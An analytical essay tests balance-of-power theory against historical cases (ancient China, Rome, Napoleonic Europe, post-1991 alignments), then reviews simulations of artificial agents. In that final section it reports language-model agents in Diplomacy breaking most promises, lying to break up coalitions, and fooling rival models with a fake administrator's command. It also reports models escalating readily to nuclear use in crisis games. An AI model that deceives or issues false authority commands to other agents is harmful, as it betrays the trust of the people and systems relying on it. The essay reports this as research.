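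John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the postwar peace. In his view, the Second World War had already taught the leading states how terrible another such war would be, and the winners were fairly content with what they had. He compared nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a jump from the fifth, and thought that someone who enjoys life would avoid both. But leaders who had lived through the First World War also knew how bad a general war could be, and another began within 21 years. Mueller could answer that Hitler was an unusual leader.

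If general wars had continued at their pre-1945 rate, the chance of having none from 1945 to 2026 would be about 29 per cent. That is low enough to suggest that something changed, but nuclear weapons are only one possible cause. Others are richer economies, American alliances and the memory of 1945.

Smaller wars have continued despite nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973 although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had them. India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons. Glenn Snyder had suggested in the 1960s that a stable nuclear balance might even encourage limited wars, because neither side expects the other to escalate. Because all these states survived, the examples cast more doubt on whether nuclear weapons guarantee peace than on whether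 they protect states from destruction.

The peace could also have been partly luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly considered using a nuclear torpedo while American ships were forcing his submarine to the surface. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the world would have had about a 44 per cent chance of avoiding it so far.

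## Have states in fact combined against the strongest?

Before nuclear weapons, a state that couldn't match a stronger neighbour needed allies. In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, it finds them because the other states can work out that they would be next. But real governments have often stayed out or joined the stronger side. Most of the evidence concerns whether one state comes to dominate a system. It is weaker evidence about peace, since a coalition usually stops a would-be hegemon by fighting it, and studying whether small states survive requires separate data.

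### Why a coalition may not form

When A, B and C hold 45, 30 and 25 units, B can't leave the rescue of C to another state. With more states, it might be able to. Suppose each of five states gains 10 if a would-be hegemon is stopped, stopping it takes any three of them, and each state that joins the coalition gives up 4. Three members would give up 12 in total, while the five states would gain 50. If exactly three have joined, none of them wants to leave, because a state that left would save 4 but lose 10. But if no state has joined, none gains by joining alone.

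Now suppose each state thinks every other state has a 50 per cent chance of joining. Its own choice matters only if exactly two of the other four join, which has a 37.5 per cent chance of happening. Joining therefore gains it 3.75 on average, less than the 4 it gives up, so all five stay out.

Economists call the hegemon's defeat a collective good, because it benefits even states that did nothing to bring it about. A state is less tempted to leave the effort to others if the coalition would certainly fail without it. This is one reason to expect large states to balance more than small ones.

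States also have to agree on whom to oppose. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth point out in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) that several states may be candidates for hegemony at once, so a coalition against one can help another become dominant. A state may reasonably side with a distant power against a slightly weaker neighbor and discover too late that the distant power was the greater danger.

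Domestic politics can hinder both alliances and rearmament. A king who wants a bigger army may have to tax nobles who have never paid tax, and they may be strong enough to refuse. In the 1930s, the Soviet Union was the only great power east of Germany, but many French conservatives distrusted it too much to want it as an ally.

The would-be hegemon can make these problems worse by luring away members of the coalition. In the example, each member of a three-state coalition gains 6 from taking part, so an offer of 7 is enough to win one over. The other two then fail unless another state replaces it in time.

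### Threats and profits

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, not simply against power. How threatening a state is depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive it seems. This would explain why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States in the Cold War, although the United States was richer than the Soviet Union and for much of the time stronger. The Soviet Union was nearer to them, and its army was in the middle of Germany. Walt studied 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states balanced against threats far more often than they gave in to them.

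Almost every alliance is against somebody, so counting them all as balancing makes balancing look common. Kaufman and colleagues count an alliance as balancing only if it aims to check a state that could dominate the whole system. When the Numidian king Massinissa helped Rome against Carthage, a dangerous neighbour, he was balancing in Walt's sense, but under the stricter rule he was bandwagoning with the future hegemon. Walt's evidence can therefore be correct and still do little to show that systems resist domination.

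Randall Schweller, in "Bandwagoning for Profit" (1994), objected that Walt had looked mainly at states under threat. A state may also join the stronger side to gain something, even when no one threatens it. Italy declared war on France four days before German troops entered Paris in June 1940. Hungary got back parts of Czechoslovakia and Romania by siding with Germany. Stalin's pact with Hitler was buck-passing, but it was also bandwagoning for profit, since it brought the Soviet Union eastern Poland.

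Fear of being next should have made Hungary refuse, but it took its share, and Germany occupied it in 1944.

### Eight studies from outside modern Europe

Waltz wrote that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Both the theory and most of the evidence for this claim came from modern Europe. Kaufman and colleagues therefore collected eight case studies of other systems, including Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They classed a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily, even if it did not control some of its neighbours.

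In these cases, they write, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony". They also checked whether states had at least tried to prevent hegemony, since a coalition can form and still lose.

Hume thought no general coalition ever formed against Rome, which is roughly true of the wider Mediterranean. In Italy, however, the Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls combined against Rome in the Third Samnite War of 298–290 BC and lost. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Collections* (2023), describes this coalition as essentially every non-Greek power in Italy that Rome didn't already control.

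A century later the Greek states helped Rome by balancing against the kings of Macedon and Syria, who were the nearer danger. One of the eight studies, by Arthur Eckstein, covers the crisis of 201–200 BC, when Rhodes, Pergamum and others asked Rome for help against the kings. Within about sixty years Macedon was a Roman province and Rome was the dominant power in Greece.

The cases may over-represent systems that ended in conquest, because empires tend to leave plenty of records and historians know most about the systems that did. *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) replies to an article by Wohlforth and his co-authors based on the same project. But this bias would only affect estimates of how common hegemony was. Waltz's claim covers every system in which states compete freely, so a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it in that form.

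Kaufman and colleagues also discuss why Europe might have been different. A conqueror gains more from conquest when it can govern the territory it takes and draw soldiers and taxes from it, and some ancient empires were good at this. Europe also had powers at its edges that could intervene when those in the middle were losing. The German historian Ludwig Dehio credited Russia and later the United States with saving the European balance in this way, but a system that already covers the whole world has no outside powers to do the same.

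### How Qin defeated six rivals

Like early modern Europe, China before its unification had sovereign territorial states, envoys, shifting alliances and frequent wars. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compares the Chinese system from 656 to 221 BC with the European one from 1495 to 1815, and asks why one ended in a universal empire and the other didn't.

For the first three hundred years, the Chinese states behaved as Waltz would expect. An alliance led by Qi checked Chu's expansion in 656 BC, and Jin checked it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, but overextended itself and fell to its neighbour Yue. Wei tried to dominate next, and Qi defeated it. By 356 BC, China's record of successful balancing was about as long as Europe's was in 1815.

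In that year Qin, a far western state that had recently lost territory to Wei, began reforms. It gave land to registered men, conscripted them, and taxed nearly everything they produced beyond subsistence. It rewarded victories with land and honours, replaced nobles in office with people chosen for their ability, and built an administration that reached individual households.

| Wars involving great powers | 656–357 BC | 356–221 BC |
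| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 161 | 95 |
| Begun by Qin | 11 (7%) | 51 (54%) |

Qin won 47 of the 51 wars it began in the later period. Other states allied in response only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three defeated Qin but did not stop its rise. Its six rivals fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, often while Qin was taking land from one of them.

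Many of the 51 attacks took only a piece of territory, which helps explain why there were only eight responses. As in the example where A demands 4 of C's units, no single loss was large enough for the bystanders to fight a general war over it. Qin took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next campaign, which also reduced the burden of fighting far from home.

Qin's rivals called uniting against it *hezong*, and Qin called preventing this *lianheng*. In 312 BC Qin was still weaker than Chu and Qi, which were allies. Qin's king offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu did so and received 6 li. Chu's furious king attacked Qin twice, was defeated both times, and lost 600 li of his own territory. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin, which then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted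 the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

The rivals also had trouble telling which state to fear. Until 288 BC Qi was at least as strong as Qin, and Qin encouraged the others to combine against Qi. They crushed it in 284. Hui thinks Qin became the unmistakable threat only then, by which time several of the others were too weak to do much about it.

European rulers who wanted to dominate the continent more often relied on what Hui calls self-weakening expedients, such as hiring mercenaries, borrowing heavily and selling public offices. Philip II of Spain defaulted on his debts several times. If Hui is right, Europe's balance of power survived partly because its would-be conquerors were bad at building states, and their opponents' skill mattered less than Europeans tended to think.

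Levine and Modica (2022), in *Survival of the Weakest*, give a different explanation of why Europe stayed competitive while later China was a hegemony. They argue that the cannon let less extractive societies survive in Europe, and they also point to the Mongol conquest of China. Two continents are too few cases to choose between these explanations with much confidence.

### Five centuries of European alliances

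Even within Europe, great powers have not balanced against every leading state. Jack Levy and William Thompson found this in a 2005 study of the five centuries since 1495, which they summarize in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007). Great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers that came equally close to dominating the global system.

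Levy and Thompson's later study, *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), found that coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when power in the global maritime system was more concentrated. States also formed more and larger alliances with the leading sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson explain this by arguing that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. In the nineteenth century, Britain's navy could ruin Austria's trade but could not capture Vienna.

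This is the best statistical support the theory has, but it supports a narrower theory than Waltz's, one about near-hegemons with large armies on the same continent as their rivals. Qin and Assyria were both such states, so they remain problems for the theory even when it is limited to land powers.

The historian Paul Schroeder thought that even European history fitted the theory badly. In "Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory" (1994), he argued that threatened European states did many things besides balance. They hid by declaring neutrality or withdrawing, joined the stronger side, or tried to "transcend" the conflict with a general agreement or new rules.

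His strongest evidence comes from the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France. European states formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815, but several of them also made peace with France or allied with it during those years. Prussia left the first coalition in 1795 and stayed neutral for eleven years. Spain also left in 1795 and was France's ally a year later. Russia allied with Napoleon in 1807. Austria fought Napoleon repeatedly, then gave him an archduchess to marry in 1810 and sent troops to help him invade Russia in 1812.

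Colin and Miriam Elman replied to Schroeder in *Correspondence* (1995). They accepted that he had shown states, taken together, don't balance, and that this was inconsistent with one of Waltz's predictions. But they thought he had made conceptual errors that undermined his contribution.

Schroeder can be right, and so can Levy and Thompson, because they count different things. A data set that records whether several powers combined against France will show balancing in 1805, while a historian who follows Prussia from year to year will mostly see it avoiding a fight. The last coalition was enough to keep France from becoming a lasting hegemon, but by then the republic of Venice and dozens of small German states had disappeared.

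States may also balance well most of the time and still usually end up under a hegemon. Hui counts six failed bids for domination in China, two of them by Qi, before Qin succeeded. The usual list for Europe between 1500 and 1945 is the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany twice, and all five failed. If each challenger had a one-in-seven chance of success, independent of the others, five failures in a row would happen about 46 per cent of the time. With ten challengers, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 79 per cent.

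So Europe's record doesn't show that its balance was much more reliable than China's. Hui would say that Qin won because of what it did, and treating each challenger's success as a matter of chance leaves that out. But one conqueror who can hold what it takes is enough to end a balance, however many earlier challengers were stopped.

### What happened to the states in between

About half the countries on an 1816 map of the world no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of Fazal's *State Death*, which suggests that balances of power don't protect every state. But that figure includes many German and Italian states absorbed in national unification, which isn't quite the same as foreign conquest.

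Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, counted a state as dead when it lost formal control of its foreign policy to another state. She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die, even though each rival has an interest in keeping the other out. She also found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival.

A buffer state between two rivals, A and B, might be in danger even if neither wants it for its own sake. Suppose taking the buffer would bring A gains of 10 and losses of 12, so A would rather leave it alone. But A would lose 20 if B took it. Invading then means a net loss of 2 for A, while waiting means an expected loss of 20 times the probability that B invades. A prefers to invade once it thinks that probability is above 10 per cent. If B's position is the same, a little suspicion on either side is enough to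 cause an invasion. The powers that partitioned Poland had similar worries about one another's gains.

Territorial disputes, rather than their position, might explain why buffer states die, however, since states with such disputes may be more likely both to lie between rivals and to die. Valeriano and Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, examine both territorial and geographic routes to state death. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tests the territorial explanation on territorial contenders, which control territory but aren't recognized by other states. It finds strong support for the claim that being a buffer is dangerous, and none for the claim that territorial disagreements explain the danger. Buffers were also more likely to lose their wars. Because the test uses different actors, it is more convincing than another look at the same list of states would have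 been.

Violent state death nearly stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes much of this to a norm against conquest, which the United States in particular supported. Nuclear weapons and nationalism may also have helped by making conquest more dangerous and conquered people harder to govern. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the United States, the strongest state in the world, led a large coalition that drove it out within seven months. The coalition rescued a weak state, but it was not a case of states combining against the strongest.

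### The coalition that didn't form after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, several realists expected other powers to combine against the United States. Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that the world would be multipolar again by about 2010. Instead the American lead grew. In a 2002 book on why no such coalition had formed, John Ikenberry put the American share of the world's military research and development at roughly 80 per cent. The American-led NATO alliance had 16 members in 1991 and now has 32.

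Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued in 2005 that other states were using a milder form of resistance called "soft balancing", meaning that they used diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to make American policy harder to carry out without building a military alliance. Their main example was the response to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion at the United Nations, and the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkey.

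Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied that this was no different from ordinary diplomatic friction. States quarrel with friends as well as hegemons, and Turkey had its own reasons to fear a war next door. The invasion also went ahead. A blog post, *Realism and the Great Balance of Power Debate* (2009), mocked the discussion as an attempt to save the theory from the awkward fact that France and Germany weren't preparing for war with the United States. The idea of soft balancing would be useful only if it predicted something that ordinary disagreement doesn't explain, such as opposition that grows with American power, whatever the issue.

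Scholars have offered better explanations for the absence of a military coalition:

| Scholar | Why no coalition formed | What should bring one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wohlforth | the American lead is too large | the lead shrinks |
| Walt | states nearer home seem more threatening | the United States becomes more threatening |
| Levy and Thompson | it is a sea power that wants markets more than land | it seeks other powers' territory |
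| Ikenberry | institutions and alliances restrain it | it abandons them |
| Waltz | balances take time | only time |

All five fit the 1990s, so that decade is no help in choosing between them. Layne later conceded that forecasts of an early coalition had been wrong, but he still defended the theory behind them. He suggested that some states were building up their forces to depend less on the United States, which he called leash-slipping.

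### How scholars read alignments in 2025 and 2026

Since then several conditions in the table have changed at once. China has grown far stronger, and in 2025 President Trump imposed high tariffs on allies and demanded Greenland, a territory of Denmark. European governments promised that year to spend much more on defence. They did so at Trump's insistence and mostly with Russia in mind, so their rearmament could be balancing against Russia, leash-slipping, or simply compliance with his demands.

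Scholars disagree about whether the international system is still unipolar. *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) maintains that it is closer to unipolarity than to anything else, because the United States has the strongest military, the largest economy and the dominant system of alliances. Joshua Shifrinson, writing for the Cato Institute, accepts that the United States is the most powerful state but thinks Brooks and Wohlforth's own indicators show that unipolarity has ended. Emma Ashford, discussed in IP Quarterly's *The Wider View*, prefers the term "unbalanced multipolarity". All of them rank the United States first, but they differ on how far behind the second state must be for the system to count as unipolar.

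In *The Multipolar Delusion*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, the Indian foreign-policy scholar Mohan (2026) attacks the consensus that power has dispersed among several centres. Mohan notes that leaders in Washington, Beijing, Moscow and New Delhi now treat this as self-evident. Fair Observer's *Is the Deep State Really That Fearful of Multipolarity?* (2026) calls the essay provocatively contrarian, pointing out that nearly all serious observers disagree with it, and suggests that "polycentrism" might be a better word. The number of observers who disagree is weak evidence against Mohan, whose complaint is that people repeat the claim without examining it. The suggested wording is more interesting, because a world can have many centres of decision while military power remains concentrated in one or two.

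The label "multipolar" may be a poor guide to how states align, as India's case shows. Its governments have long favoured a multipolar world, in which they expect India to have more influence. Foreign Affairs' *What Kind of Great Power Will India Be?* (2025) argues that this preference has become counterproductive, because China has pulled much further ahead of India over the past two decades. If American power declined, China would be more likely to benefit than India. Shidore, in *India's Multialignment and Democratization of the International Order*, attributes India's habit of working with many partners at once to self-interest, not ideology, and says it produces both cooperation and friction with the United States.

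India's acceptance of American help against China fits Walt's theory that states balance against threats better than Waltz's theory that they balance against power. China is weaker than the United States, but it is nearer and has a border dispute with India, so it makes sense for India to treat it as the greater threat. The Greek states that sided with Rome against Macedon reasoned the same way.

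The partnership between China and Russia is the closest thing to a coalition against the United States. They hold joint exercises, and Chinese trade has helped Russia withstand sanctions, but they have no mutual defence treaty. China's military build-up is also consistent with internal balancing, though a state that had grown so rich might have built a large navy even without a rival. The opposing group is still small compared with the American alliances in Europe and Asia, as Levy and Thompson's findings would suggest.

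### What would count as a refutation?

Waltz replied that he was explaining a whole system, not the foreign policy of each state, and this answers many of these cases. For example, Chu's greed in 312 BC and Prussia's neutrality in 1795 do not contradict a theory that balances of power recur.

That reply works best in Europe, where the system did return to balance. It didn't in the ancient cases, and Kaufman and colleagues note that outcomes alone would refute the theory there. They looked at whether states tried to balance partly to give the theory a second chance. A defender can reasonably judge the theory by outcomes or by efforts, but it is inconsistent to excuse Prussia because balance returned and then excuse the victims of Qin because they tried.

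Waltz also replied that a new balance would form after the Cold War, but that his theory couldn't predict when. This may be true, but it means no amount of waiting could prove him wrong. A hegemony that lasts for centuries matters to the people under it even if it eventually ends. The Qin dynasty collapsed within fifteen years of unifying China, but the Han dynasty soon reunited the empire and ruled it for most of the next four centuries.

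In his review *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Daniel Nexon concluded that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. In a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, he allowed that one might save a weak version, in which anarchy pushes states to balance but the system needn't end up balanced. He objected that this version is also compatible with rival theories, since someone who expects hegemons to keep emerging can also believe that other states try to stop them.

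A defender could avoid this by saying in advance what would count as failure. To test the claim that states resist a near-hegemon, one could set a threshold, say a third of the great powers' military strength, and check whether states ally and arm more often once a land power crosses it. If they didn't, over many cases, the claim would be wrong. Levy and Thompson's results suggest that it would pass this test in Europe. The claim that hegemonies don't last needs a time limit. If the limit is a century, the claim is false as a universal rule, because the hegemonies of Rome and Han China lasted longer.

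The prediction that a coalition will form against the United States also needs a deadline. This could be December 2041, fifty years after the Soviet Union dissolved. A defender who thinks that is too soon could name a later year, but so far most people who make the prediction haven't given one.

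## What happens when artificial agents play balance-of-power games?

A researcher can run a simulated system of states thousands of times and change one rule at a time, whereas nobody can rerun European history without Britain to see whether Napoleon would have won. The first simulated states followed fixed rules. Later ones learned by trial and error, and many recent ones are controlled by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

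### States that follow fixed rules

In 1977 Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka simulated a world of 98 states on a map of hexagons. On its turn, each state compared its power with its neighbours' and looked for one it could beat. The attacker and its target could both recruit allies, and the winners took territory from the losers. The simulation usually ended with one state ruling the whole map. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll extended the model in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990) and also found that systems of states following realist rules often collapsed into one empire.

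How often one state conquers all the others depends partly on how long the simulation runs. Suppose there are ten states, conquered states never return, and each round has a 1 per cent chance that one state conquers another. A single state remains in about 7 per cent of runs after 500 rounds and in more than 99 per cent after 2,000. Simulations are therefore better for showing what slows conquest than for showing whether a system can last for ever.

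*The management of power in a warring state system* used a large simulation to compare balancing, collective security and laissez-faire. Collective security did better than balancing, both for individual states and for the system. This makes sense, because states that balance may not act until several of their neighbours are gone. But a programmer can instruct every agent to help a state under attack, while real states can leave that to others.

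In *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), Lars-Erik Cederman divided simulated states into predators, which attacked neighbours they clearly outmatched, and states content with what they had. In some of his runs, defensive alliances and an advantage for defenders made it more likely that one state would take over. These conditions probably kept most predators small, so when one did manage to expand, no other state was large enough to stop it.

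### Agents that learn by trial and error

In these older models, the programmer decides whether agents form alliances. Reinforcement learning leaves more of that decision to the agents, which try actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) reports that self-interested agents trained this way did not discover alliances on their own in the games studied.

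In one game, three players each choose between two actions. A player who chooses differently from the other two loses, and those two share the prize. If one player always makes the same choice, the other two could both choose the opposite and take half each, but they learn to copy that player, and all three get a third. An agent that switches alone gets nothing, so neither learns to go first. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games and found that 54 per cent could put two players in a dilemma like this, where both would gain from an alliance but each has a reason not to commit to it.

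In another of their games, each player starts with five chips and on its turn gives one away or discards it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins, and players who tie share the prize. Two players who exchange chips can therefore beat the third. Agents that learned independently discarded their chips and all tied. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that returned every gift, its partner learned to give, and the two beat the third player.

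The researchers then let agents sign contracts, which the game enforced. Two agents with contracts reliably beat a third without them, and when all three could sign, they competed to be in the winning pair. Penalties for breaking a contract also worked, but only after the researchers forced agents to sign some contracts during training, because early failures would otherwise have taught them never to sign.

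Wagner had warned that enforceable agreements between two actors can endanger a third, and here that happened among agents that nobody had programmed to conspire. The contracts were only between pairs, so the three agents couldn't protect themselves with a treaty that covered everyone. Being unable to form alliances can help or hurt an agent's chances of survival. It protected the third player from a conspiracy in the game with chips, but in the game with the stubborn player it protected the one whom the others should have combined against.

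### Seven powers on a board

The board game *Diplomacy* is closer to a real balance of power, because its players can ally, grow and eliminate one another. Seven players each control a European power on a map from before the First World War. Each of the map's 34 supply centres supports one army or fleet, and a player needs 18 to win. As in Niou and Ordeshook's theory, the threshold is more than half.

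Rosen, in *Diplomacy and International Relations Theory*, observes that *Diplomacy* players regularly combine against a leader, and that a leader usually wins when the others pursue short-term gains and turn on it too late. But a player must expand to win. Under the scoring system Rosen describes, players who agree to a draw divide seven points. Three survivors get 2.33 each, while seven would get 1 each, the same as for surviving someone else's victory. A coalition that has stopped a leader therefore has good reason to eliminate its weakest members before it agrees to a draw. Because the scoring rewards these eliminations, *Diplomacy* is a poor test of whether every member survives, though it is a fair test of whether a hegemon emerges.

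In 2022 Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy by combining a language model with a planning algorithm. *DipLLM* (2025) adapts a language model to the version of the game without negotiation, and tests it in games where one program plays a single power and six copies of another program play the rest. Tests like this measure how well a program plays, not whether the players balance.

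Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In their main test, each model tested played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. After each round of negotiation, the players rated one another on a scale from ally to enemy. For all but one model, relations between a player and the others worsened steeply as that player gained centres.

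That looks like balancing, but the paper describes the result in two ways. According to the text, the other players think worse of the growing power, as balance-of-power theory would predict. But a caption describes the growing power as coming to see everyone else as an enemy, which may only mean that it plans to attack them.

A coalition also depends on its members keeping their promises. Duffy and colleagues tracked promises in eight games for each of four models and found that the models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of them on average. The models mostly kept promises to stay neutral, but they broke about 60 to 78 per cent of promises to join an attack or support another player's units, which are the promises a coalition needs most. If two partners each break 70 per cent of such promises independently, both will keep them only 9 per cent of the time. Some of this may have been incompetence,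 since the models often wrote orders that the game rejected and had particular trouble with support orders.

Good relations may also have held back a strong player. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored similarly when players could negotiate, but o3 was clearly better without negotiation. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its allies made it less likely to take their territory.

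In another experiment, all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to break up the coalition. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness rarely worked. Lies worked 11 per cent of the time, and a fake administrator's command 31 per cent. Qin also broke up alliances with false promises and rumours, but it had to deceive a different court each time. In the experiment, the same small model played all six enemies, so a trick that fooled one was likely to fool the others.

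Nobody seems to have used games between artificial agents for the most obvious test of the theory, which is whether the distribution of power predicts how many players survive. Van Belle ran this test in 1998 with people playing a seven-player simulation over the internet. Duffy and colleagues' software already records every player's centres and eliminations, so researchers could use it to run a similar test with language models.

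### Does a third agent cause war?

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same language model play a much simpler game, a version of the security dilemma. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. An agent does best by attacking while the others do nothing. Peace is second best, mutual attack is third, and doing nothing while another agent attacks is worst. The game otherwise stops after ten periods, but the agents normally don't know that.

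OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of the basic version and 20 of each variation, 320 games in all. The third column below follows from the number of attackers in each war.

| Version | Games with war | Agents that attacked | Wars that began in the first period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents | 65% | 49% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 62% | 59 of 65 |
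| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% | 26% | 33 of 34 |
| Two agents that know the game has ten periods | 100% | 83% | 60 of 80 |

Chupilkin concludes that multipolarity makes conflict more likely. Some of the increase is automatic, because a single attack ends the game and three agents can attack instead of two. If each of two agents attacks independently with probability a, the chance of war is 1 − (1 − a)². A war rate of 65 per cent then implies that a is about 0.41. With the same probability of attack, three agents would go to war 1 − 0.59³, or about 79 per cent, of the time. The actual figure of 81.3 per cent is barely higher, so on this calculation adding a third agent hardly changed how likely each agent was to attack.

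But the calculation treats four very different models as one. Chupilkin also reports the results with each model left out in turn, so one can work out each model's war rate and repeat the calculation.

| Model | War with two agents | Expected with three, if each agent is as likely to attack as before | War with three agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% |
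| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| All four | 65% | 71% | 81% |

If behavior had not changed, adding a third agent would have raised the number of wars from 52 to about 57. It rose to 65, so the added agent alone explains only about a third of the increase.

Most of the remainder comes from Sonnet, which had no wars in 20 games with two agents and six in 20 games with three. This difference is unlikely to be luck. If Sonnet's agents had the same chance of attacking in both versions, whatever that chance was, results at least this lopsided would occur at most about 1 per cent of the time.

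The number of attackers in each war also suggests that the agents' behaviour changed. If agents had attacked independently, the two-agent games would have produced about 26 wars with two attackers, close to the actual 27. In the three-agent games, all three agents would have attacked in about 18 wars, but they did so in 33. The change is a reasonable response to the payoffs, because an agent that expects each rival to attack with a probability of 20 per cent faces a 36 per cent risk that at least one of two rivals will attack.

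So a third agent does make the others more aggressive in this game, but it is much less clear that the result is about multipolarity. An attack has no particular target and harms every agent that did nothing. Agents can't stay out of someone else's war, help the victim or unite against the attacker, so the third agent adds only danger. Deutsch and Singer favoured having several powers largely because a third can also mediate or become an ally. A better test would let agents choose whom to attack and whom to defend.

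Communication also has an odd effect. Agents see each other's messages only in later periods, but nearly all the wars begin in the first. First-period wars fell from 51 to 33 when communication was allowed, and since no agent had yet read a message, the messages themselves can't have caused the drop. Agents may have behaved more peacefully because they expected to communicate, or because their instructions mentioned it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports a stabilizing effect, but there each player receives a short message from its counterpart before acting, so the messages can affect even the first move.

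The agents that knew when the game would end reasoned backwards. In the tenth and last period there is no future peace to protect, so both should attack. That leaves no peace to protect in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Three quarters of these games ended immediately, although two agents that stayed peaceful for all ten periods would have done better. Looking ahead keeps a group together in Acemoglu and colleagues' game, but here it led agents to attack.

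### Adding dominance or elimination

Chupilkin's agents are equally strong and can't grow. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) instead introduces a dominant agent into a group of four that share a resource for twelve rounds. Across eleven models, this reduced the survival rate by 64.9 per cent on average compared with groups of equals. Survival here depends on managing the resource, not on avoiding conquest. The weaker agents had no way to communicate, punish the dominant one or form a coalition, so the experiment shows what a dominant agent does when balancing is impossible, rather than whether preponderance is dangerous in general.

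Elimination does occur in *SocialGym* (2026), a collection of games for testing models' social skills. In one game, Dead Last, players eliminate one another before a final round in which the survivors decide how to split the prize. This resembles the situation Acemoglu and colleagues analysed, and it would be useful to know whether language models refuse dangerous partnerships more often than the Hawaii undergraduates did. But *SocialGym* measures how well each model does across many kinds of game, not how often it refuses such partnerships. Its players also don't become stronger by capturing territory, as players in *Diplomacy* can.

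### Crises between two nuclear powers

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several early language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne tested newer models in 21 simulated nuclear crises between two states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

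Weapons can keep the peace between these players only if threats deter, and they rarely did. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats or strikes. Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Players reached all-out nuclear war only three times, twice because of a feature of the game that occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one.

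GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, despite having greater nuclear strength than its opponents, who had learned that it wouldn't use its nuclear weapons. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won six of eight games. Payne takes this as evidence against theories in which material power determines outcomes. The games do show that the same distribution of weapons can lead to very different results. But each deadline came with its own scenario, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

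The outcome also depended on which models played. In a scenario about defending an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. In the same scenario, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached the threat of strategic nuclear war. Waltz's method of explaining outcomes by the structure of a system has trouble accounting for this difference. But his argument about balancing involves states gaining allies, which requires at least three states, and these games have only two.

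Payne also finds strong support for power-transition theory, because models in those scenarios always argued that they had to act before their opportunity passed. But they had been told in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this in its reasoning. A more convincing test would give the players forecasts of each side's strength and let them work out whether to fight now.

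Models have behaved more calmly in other experiments. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same background reading and choices as students who had taken part in geopolitical simulations, on topics including the trade war between the United States and China and tensions over Greenland. The models tended to favour stability and rarely justified their choices by the need to balance power. The task may explain much of the difference from Payne's results. These models chose economic, security and political actions from a list, whereas Payne's had to defeat an opponent in games that always had a winner.

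Two further studies widen the range of situations. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played 3,604 games about pressure over Greenland, a dispute between allies. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers nuclear proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. Proliferation and arms control are useful additions because states make these decisions while power is still shifting, before a crisis begins.

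### From simulations to theory, states and AI in use

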